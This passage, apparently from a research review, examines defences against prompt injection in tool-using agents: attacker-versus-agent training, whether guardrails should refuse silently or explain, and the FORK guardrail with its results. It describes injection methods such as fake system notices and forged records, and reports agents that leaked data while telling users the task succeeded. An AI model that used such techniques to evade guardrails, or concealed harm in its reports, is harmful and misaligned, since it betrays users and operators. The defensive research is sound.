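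*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared an attacker that revised its injection after each query with one that made the same number of independent attempts. Revision succeeded more often, especially with many queries. However, the researchers' tool could return the target's full session, its token probabilities and comments from judge models, which is far more than most real attackers would see.

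### Using the attacker's feedback to train the agent

An attacker that adapts to an agent can also supply training material, because it keeps looking for weaknesses that remain after the agent has learned to resist earlier attacks. CoER's training has three stages:

1. Two larger models attack the untrained agent. The attacker learns to imitate 3,995 of their successful sessions, including any failed injections that came before the success.
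2. The attacker and the agent train against each other through reinforcement learning. The attacker earns 1 point if the agent takes the harmful action. The agent earns 1 point for finishing the user's task safely, loses 0.2 if it stays safe but doesn't finish, and loses 1 if it takes the harmful action.
3. Saved attackers from this contest attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as they carry out similar tasks. Programs check the results, and the agent learns to imitate 5,760 sessions in which a stronger model finished the task safely.

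The scoring discourages the agent from refusing to work. An agent that never finishes anything scores −0.2 per session, and it does better by attempting a task whenever its chance of finishing safely is more than two-thirds of its chance of taking the harmful action. Attempting a task can therefore raise its expected score even when the harmful action is somewhat more likely than a safe finish.

In half of the attacked sessions during the contest, the attacker or the agent faces an earlier version of its opponent. Earlier attackers stop the agent from forgetting how to resist them, and earlier agents give the attacker more varied behaviour to exploit. In preliminary GPT-Red experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The benefit in CoER was modest, with attacks succeeding 25.8% of the time against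 an agent trained with earlier opponents and 28.1% against one trained without them.

### How the trained agent does against other attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested the agent against their own attacker and against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The test with GPT-5.4 used tasks from *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take many steps. GPT-5.4 could rewrite each failed attack once.

| | Untrained | After the contest | After imitation |
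|---|---|---|---|
| CoER attacker: attacks that succeeded | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| CoER attacker: tasks finished safely | 39.6% | 54.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4: attacks that succeeded | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.4: tasks finished safely | 37.8% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Imitation nearly eliminated successful attacks by CoER's own attacker but made little difference against GPT-5.4, whose successes fell from 150 to 134 in 949 cases, a drop that could be due to chance. The agent seems to have learned to resist mainly the kinds of attack it was trained on. GPT-5.4 comes from a different family of models, and the training did not include AgentLAB's types of attack goal. The 0.2% figure therefore does not reliably predict how the agent would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

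Other versions of the agent were trained with parts of the method missing. An agent that skipped the contest and imitated stronger models facing fixed attacks was compromised in 15.0% of cases. Replacing the fixed attacks with the saved attackers lowered this to 6.0%. Keeping the fixed attacks but starting from the agent that had been through the contest lowered it to 9.0%, and making both changes lowered it to 0.25%. Much of the improvement thus came from copying stronger models, and GLM-5.2 itself was compromised in only 0.4% of cases. The saved attackers clearly helped, but they both wrote better injections and adapted to the agent's responses, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

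The same attackers also compromised the agent in more cases when they had more attempts. A single attempt compromised it in three of the 1,187 cases. Eight attempts, two from each of four saved attackers, compromised it at least once in 59 cases (5.0%).

The researchers also froze the finished agent and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of 0.59%, or seven successes, and then fell again. The agent may be hard to attack, but the attacker also had little to learn from, since at 0.36% it succeeds about once in 280 attempts. AutoInject's grades were meant to solve this same problem. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained alone were more likely to fall back on a few strategies and did worse against other defenders.

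*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), another training method, had a very different result when its agent was frozen. Its search program favoured injections that worked and took effect late, and its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The program had many successes to build on from the start, whereas CoER's attacker had almost none, so that attacker's failure to improve is weak evidence that no better attack exists. GPT-5.4 had already found successful attacks in 14.1% of its cases.

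### Rejecting aloud and ignoring in silence

One of CoER's examples shows how an agent's visible response can change with training. A user asked the agent to deal with an urgent email and buy some light bulbs. A payload disguised as a system notice told the agent to send out a phone number. The untrained agent bought the bulbs and sent the number. After training against the attacker, it bought the bulbs, identified the notice as phishing and refused to send the number. After imitating the stronger models, it bought the bulbs and did nothing about the notice.

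This case was selected from logs that left out many safe sessions, so it doesn't show how often the final agent stays silent. CoER scores only what the agent does, not whether it warns anyone. But its method for choosing sessions to imitate penalised repetition and wordiness, which may have favoured silence. CoDeL, by contrast, rewards open rejection. A step that identifies and refuses the attack earns 2 points, an unclear response loses 0.5, and carrying out the attack loses 8.

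Neither study tested whether silence gives an attacker less information, but it probably does. If the agent calls a notice phishing, an attacker who can read the reply learns that the agent noticed the instruction and that the disguise needs work. If the agent buys the bulbs without mentioning the notice, the attacker can't tell whether it recognised the attack or overlooked it. When these explanations are equally likely, an open rejection gives the attacker one bit of information by showing which is true. Man and colleagues similarly note that a silent guardrail reveals only its decision.

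When a model neither carries out an injected instruction nor mentions it, even researchers can have trouble telling why. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test where Anthropic's Claude Haiku, while carrying out a security audit, received a planted instruction to raise someone's permissions. It reported that the audit was complete and that no immediate action was needed. The study treats this as a deliberate rejection, but acknowledges that its measure of resistance cannot distinguish such rejections from cases where the instruction did not fit into the agent's work.

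Silence hides this information only if the agent is consistent. If it normally speaks up when it recognises an attack, its silence suggests that it didn't notice. Its actions can also reveal the information. In the shopping example, the agent's decision to search more broadly gave the attacker material for the next injection, even though the agent issued no refusal.

The benefit of keeping the agent silent may also be small. Hiding the agent's latest behaviour lowered the score of CoER's attacker by only about two points, and a silent agent would hide less than that. But the test used the untrained agent, and silence could matter more with an agent that often explains why it rejected an injection.

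Silence about an attack also leaves the user without a warning. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a study of how researchers test agents, recommends judging a defence partly on whether it reports blocked attacks to the operator. In the study's one successful attack on a leading model, the agent sent out private data and told the user only that the original task had succeeded.

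An agent could avoid this trade-off by continuing its work without comment and reporting the injection in a log that only the operator can read. If the attacker is a stranger who sent an email, the agent can also warn the user directly, because the attacker sees such warnings only when he tests injections on an account of his own.

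## What a guardrail should say when it rejects an action

An agent can ignore an injected instruction without comment, but a guardrail that blocks a tool call has to return something because the agent is waiting for a result. If the guardrail explains why it blocked the call, the agent may be able to correct the call, but an attacker who reads the explanation could use it to improve the attack.

Man and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a rent payment. A user asks an agent to read a file of notices from the landlord and adjust the rent accordingly. The file announces a rise of €100 on a rent of €1,100. An attacker has added a line to it that gives a new account for all future payments. The agent proposes one change to the scheduled payment, with the correct amount and the attacker's account number, and the guardrail blocks it. The guardrail could then send one of three messages:

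- **A fixed sentence.** The agent reads only that the request can't be completed as it stands. The attacker learns little, but the agent gives up and the rent stays at €1,100.
- **The rule.** The guardrail explains that the recipient of a recurring payment must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent looks for a second record, the attacker forges one in the next tool result, and the rent goes to the attacker.
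- **The limits of the user's request.** The guardrail points out that the last rent went to the old account and that the request covers the amount, not the recipient. The agent proposes the change again with only the new amount, and the guardrail approves it. The message contains no condition that the attacker could meet by making a false claim.

Man and colleagues call a guardrail silent if it returns nothing or a fixed message, and explanatory if it writes a message about the particular rejection. They call an explanation a "safe disclosure" if it helps the agent finish the authorised task without making the attacker more likely to eventually succeed.

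### The case for a fixed message

If a guardrail returns the same message for every rejection, the message reveals only that the action was rejected. An attacker can often learn this anyway by checking whether the action took effect. Even this can be enough for an attack, as with the padding oracle or the blocked file read in *Causality Laundering*.

Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, use fixed messages. According to Amazon, a developer who sets one up must supply one message of up to 500 characters for blocked prompts and another for blocked replies. A detailed error message can also carry the attacker's words back to the agent, so CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data from steering an agent's plan, removes error text that may contain an injection.

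A fixed message doesn't help if other parts of the response vary. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a page for developers who use its software, gives an example of a blocked request with the message "Blocked due to policy violation." Other fields in the same response show that the filter detected violence in the prompt, not the reply. If five categories were equally likely, the category alone would provide 2.3 bits beyond the fact of the block. An application that passes the whole response to its users therefore reveals why the request was blocked, even though the message is fixed.

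### The case for an explanation

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, object to guardrails that end the session when they detect an attack, because this also ends the user's task. Their guardrail instead gives the agent an analysis of the risky call and lets it continue. They tested the same detector both ways on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both cases, but the agent finished 43% of users' tasks with the analysis and 21% when the guardrail ended the session. The version that ended sessions also had an input filter, which may account for some of the difference.

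In another test, Mou and colleagues varied how much information the agent received about each risky call, using indirect injections from another agent benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB). Attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent saw the full analysis and 26% when it saw only a safety rating. The explanation made this agent safer as well as more useful, probably because the injected text was still in its input and a rating alone didn't show which instruction to disregard.

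*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about tasks that are only partly unsafe. A guardrail that can only allow or block has to treat the landlord's notice and the attacker's line as one unsafe task. The paper's guardrail, TRIAD, can also give the agent written feedback and have it revise its plan. On ASB's indirect injections, an agent running Qwen3-32B finished 62% of users' tasks with TRIAD and 16% with ToolSafe, which gives the agent a hint that the paper describes as generic. The two systems also use different detectors, so the wording of the feedback explains only part of this gap.

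Refusing to act can also be dangerous, for example when driving. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails in simulated driving and argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a guardrail should correct a risky action instead of only blocking it.

The benefit of an explanation is smaller in some other tests. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on customer-service tasks with a guardrail that enforces company rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing an order. When the guardrail reported only that a call had not gone through, the agents hit 983 blocks and later corrected 34 of the denied actions. When it also named the broken rule and added a hint, they hit 719 blocks and corrected 48. The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

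*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of denial in 70 attack cases. After at least one denial, the agent still finished the user's task in 50% of cases if the guardrail gave its reasons, 33% if it returned a generic sentence and 35% if it returned nothing. With so few cases, the advantage of giving reasons could be due to chance.

None of these comparisons included an attacker who read the explanation and responded to it, so they measure how explanations help the agent but not how they help an attacker.

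### A guardrail with a protected copy of the request

FORK, the guardrail that Man and colleagues built, checks every tool call and reply before it takes effect. Their attacker reads the public trajectory and can rewrite the user's messages and the tool results.

The attacker can't alter the guardrail's copy of the user's request, because the platform records it on arrival and passes it only to the guardrail. The operator also gives the guardrail a description of the agent's job and of what each tool does. Only the request and these descriptions can authorise an action, though a tool result can supply facts, such as the new rent.

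The guardrail is a language model with two sets of written instructions, which Man and colleagues call skills. Decision skills cover what to approve. For example, one has the guardrail reject an action again if it comes back in another form, such as several smaller steps. Another lets the authorised part of a call go ahead when the rest is unauthorised. Each skill lists its exceptions, so that a lesson from one attack doesn't make the guardrail refuse too broadly.

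In one test, a user asked only for flight and car rental prices, and the attacker added a request for a calendar entry. An untrained version of the guardrail noted in its private record that the user had not asked for the entry, but approved it because it seemed harmless. This version let the entry through in two of five attempts, while the trained guardrail never did.

Disclosure skills cover what the guardrail writes after a rejection. One deals with confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. The guardrail may state that the destination in the blocked call isn't approved, but it must not name the approved ones, say how many there are, or comment on other candidates, because a series of denials could reveal the list. The skill restricts only the wording, so an attacker who can get the agent to propose a payment to one candidate after another may still learn something from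 each approval or rejection.

The guardrail has instructions to decide before it writes the message, so that the disclosure skills don't influence what it approves. But it does both in a single call to the language model, so nothing outside the model enforces the order.

### Training against an attacker who reads every message

The skills are plain text, which training rewrites without changing the model. Man and colleagues wrote 65 training pairs, each with a harmless goal and a harmful one set in the same simulated world with the same tools. If both goals involve changing a scheduled payment, the guardrail can't do well by rejecting all such changes and has to distinguish the change the user authorised from the one they didn't.

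The training works as follows:

1. The attacker makes five attempts at each harmful goal. It reads every message from the guardrail and starts each new attempt with a summary of the earlier ones.
2. A program checks the simulated world to see which goals took effect. Harm counts even if the agent later reverses it.
3. A language model reviews the results and draws lessons for the guardrail. A successful attack may show that a decision was too lenient or that a message gave too much away. A harmless task that failed after a rejection may show that a decision was too strict.
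4. Another model call revises the guardrail's skills. The attacker has skills too, which the system revises in separate rounds using only what a real attacker could have seen.

Like CoER, the system also trains against earlier opponents. It keeps every version of both sides and measures M, a table in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is the success rate of attacker i against guardrail j. If x and y are the probabilities of choosing each attacker and each guardrail, the average success rate is xᵀMy. The system chooses the attackers' probabilities to solve

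max over x of min over y of xᵀMy.

This gives the mix of attackers that does best even against the guardrails most resistant to it. The system also gives every other version a small chance of being chosen.

On the training pairs, the attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first revision of the guardrail and to 32.7% after the second. Two more revisions did not lower it further, so Man and colleagues used the guardrail from the second revision.

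### Results against an adaptive attacker

For testing, they built FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios adapted mainly from AgentDojo and AgentLAB. In 474 of them, a legitimate user has made a request and an attacker interferes. Another language model, GLM-5, plays the attacker and revises its injections in response to the guardrail's messages. Each scenario allows five attempts, and a goal, whether the attacker's or the user's, counts as achieved if any attempt achieves it. Both rates are therefore higher than they would be for a single attempt.

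The table shows the attack success rate in the 474 scenarios. FORK ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 here.

| Agent | No guardrail | ToolSafe's guardrail | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 47.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9% | 62.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.0% | 54.6% | 22.1% |
| Mean | 78.4% | 55.0% | 14.1% |

With no attacker present, the agents completed an average of 87.1% of their tasks with FORK and 87.6% without a guardrail. Part of FORK's lead over ToolSafe comes from using a much larger model than ToolSafe's guardrail. When FORK ran on Qwen3-32B, its mean attack success rate was 23.9%, still less than half of ToolSafe's.

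These results compare whole guardrails, so they don't show whether the messages matter. To test this, Man and colleagues compared several versions of the guardrail, using the same agent (Qwen3-Next-80B) and guardrail model (Qwen3-32B). The version with hand-written rules had no learned skills, but it already had careful instructions. It had to describe a problem that others could check, not reveal its detection methods, and never suggest a remedy that someone could satisfy merely by claiming something. The message about two transaction records in the rent example would have broken these instructions.

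| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message, no learned skills | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written disclosure rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned skills (FORK) | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| Learned skills, messages hidden from the training attacker | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

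With hand-written rules, explaining rejections raised the attack success rate by nine percentage points and task completion by only 1.5. With learned skills, the attack success rate was close to that of the fixed message, and the agent completed 9.8 points more of its tasks under attack. The nine-point and 9.8-point increases are each about three standard errors if the scenarios are independent. The 0.8-point difference in attack success rate between FORK and the fixed message has a margin of about six points either way, so FORK could still be somewhat less secure than the fixed message.

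The last row shows a guardrail trained against an attacker who saw a fixed sentence instead of the guardrail's messages. When tested against an attacker who could read the messages, it was no more secure than the guardrail with hand-written rules. The training evidently has to include an attacker who can exploit a careless explanation.

Man and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost. A second run could produce different skills, and the standard errors don't cover that variation. But every change they made to the training method raised the attack success rate, so luck is less likely to explain all of FORK's advantage.

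### Where the gains come from

The untrained guardrail with a fixed message cut successful attacks from 95.0% to 30.3%. Most of FORK's protection therefore comes from its basic rule about who can authorise an action and its protected copy of the request, while training mainly restored usefulness.

In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail model, Man and colleagues first added the learned skills for decisions only and kept the fixed message, then added the learned messages. The recovery rate is how often the agent still finished the user's task in attacked attempts that had at least one rejection.

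| | Fixed message, untrained | Learned decisions, fixed message | Learned decisions and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 38.5% | 58.1% | 79.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 64.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 22.8% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Tool calls per completed task | 24.7 | 25.8 | 19.0 |

Learned decisions raised the recovery rate but slightly lowered the share of tasks completed. The measures cover different cases because the recovery rate excludes attempts without a rejection, while a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. Learned messages improved both measures and reduced the number of tool calls the agent needed. Nobody tested learned messages with untrained decisions, so part of the messages' benefit may depend on the better decisions.

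Judging by the logs from the rent scenario, the messages may help by correcting the agent's mistakes about the task. In one run, an injected note had misled the agent into trying to change the user's Spotify subscription instead of the rent. The guardrail blocked the call and pointed out which scheduled payment was the rent, and the agent then changed the right one by the right amount. The agent made the authorised change in four of five attempts with FORK and in none with a fixed message.

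More capable agents may need such help less. Under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.6% of its tasks without a guardrail and 84.7% with FORK, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.3% without a guardrail and 88.2% with FORK. Man and colleagues compared fixed and learned messages only with Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest of the three agents, so the size of the benefit for the other two is unknown.

### Why fixed attacks hide the cost of explaining

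The injections in AgentDojo never change, so they can't use a message that reveals what to forge. Attacks there succeeded 1.2% of the time with the fixed message and 2.7% with hand-written disclosure rules. A developer who ran only this test would see a difference of 1.5 points, compared with nine on FORK-World.

ToolSafe's guardrail shows the same contrast. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent, it reduced the attack success rate to 5.3% on AgentDojo but only to 54.6% on FORK-World. But FORK-World's attacker can also rewrite the user's messages and has five attempts instead of one, so the gap can't all be due to what the attacker reads.

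No attacker on AgentDojo reads the guardrail's messages, so if the small rise there isn't due to chance, explanations must have helped the attacks in some other way. An agent that gives up after a fixed refusal makes no more calls for an attacker to redirect, but one that gets an explanation may keep working and read more injected text. The same effect could account for some of the nine points on FORK-World.

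A direct test would give the agent the full explanation but show the attacker used in testing only a fixed sentence. Man and colleagues hid the messages this way only during training. Such a test would show how much the attacker gains from reading the explanation, like the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues hid feedback from the CoER attacker.

### Rules that an attacker can know

Revealing the rule about two transaction records is risky because the attacker can forge a record. It is safer to explain a rule when the attacker can't fake what it requires.

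Sankar and colleagues' guardrail takes its facts from the company's own database and a record of earlier actions, never from text in a tool result. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact change the customer saw. An attacker who reads that the customer must confirm can write that the customer has already done so, but the guardrail ignores the claim, so he would have to get the customer to approve the change. The researchers did not test the guardrail against an attacker who reads its denials, and they note that it can't stop harm caused by the text of a reply.

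Ma and colleagues tested a guardrail against an attacker who knows its rule. In their guardrail, a language model answers set questions about each tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient, and a fixed policy turns the answers into a decision. They gave it 95 harmful calls along with an injection that revealed the questions and the answers needed for approval. The injection changed some answers, most often the one about risk, but the guardrail approved none of the calls because they still conflicted with the user's request, which the attacker couldn't change. They tested only one fixed injection, so an attacker who kept revising it might have done better.

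FORK's protected copy of the request has the same purpose, but it can't be used to check details that the user left open. In the rent example, the user asked the agent to follow the landlord's notice, so the new rent comes from the same file as the attacker's account number. If the attacker had changed the rise from €100 to €400, the payment would still have been consistent with the request.

### Who can read the guardrail's messages

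FORK's attacker acts as a compromised relay between the user and the agent. The protected copy helps against such a relay only if the platform records the request before the relay handles it. Malware on the user's own computer could alter the request before the platform receives it.

A malicious customer using a customer-service chatbot reads every refusal directly. In FORK-World's 203 scenarios of this type, FORK lowered the mean attack success rate from 62.5% to 27.5%. The guardrail has no trustworthy request to refer to in these scenarios, only the operator's description of the agent's job. Man and colleagues warn that it may reject too much in such deployments.

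If an agent working in a group chat or a public code repository repeats the guardrail's messages there, outsiders can read them and reply with new text for the agent to read. This puts the agent in a similar position to one behind a compromised relay, except that outsiders usually can't rewrite the user's request.

A stranger who sends an email doesn't see the guardrail's messages unless the agent passes them on. The sender could use an injection to request this, just as the planted text in Chinaei's example had the agent report a denied file read.

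An attacker can practise on his own account and learn from the guardrail's explanations. If the guardrail cites a rule about transaction records, that rule probably applies to every customer, so he can use it to plan attacks on any of them. If it says only that the action went beyond what the user asked for, he learns only about the request he typed himself.
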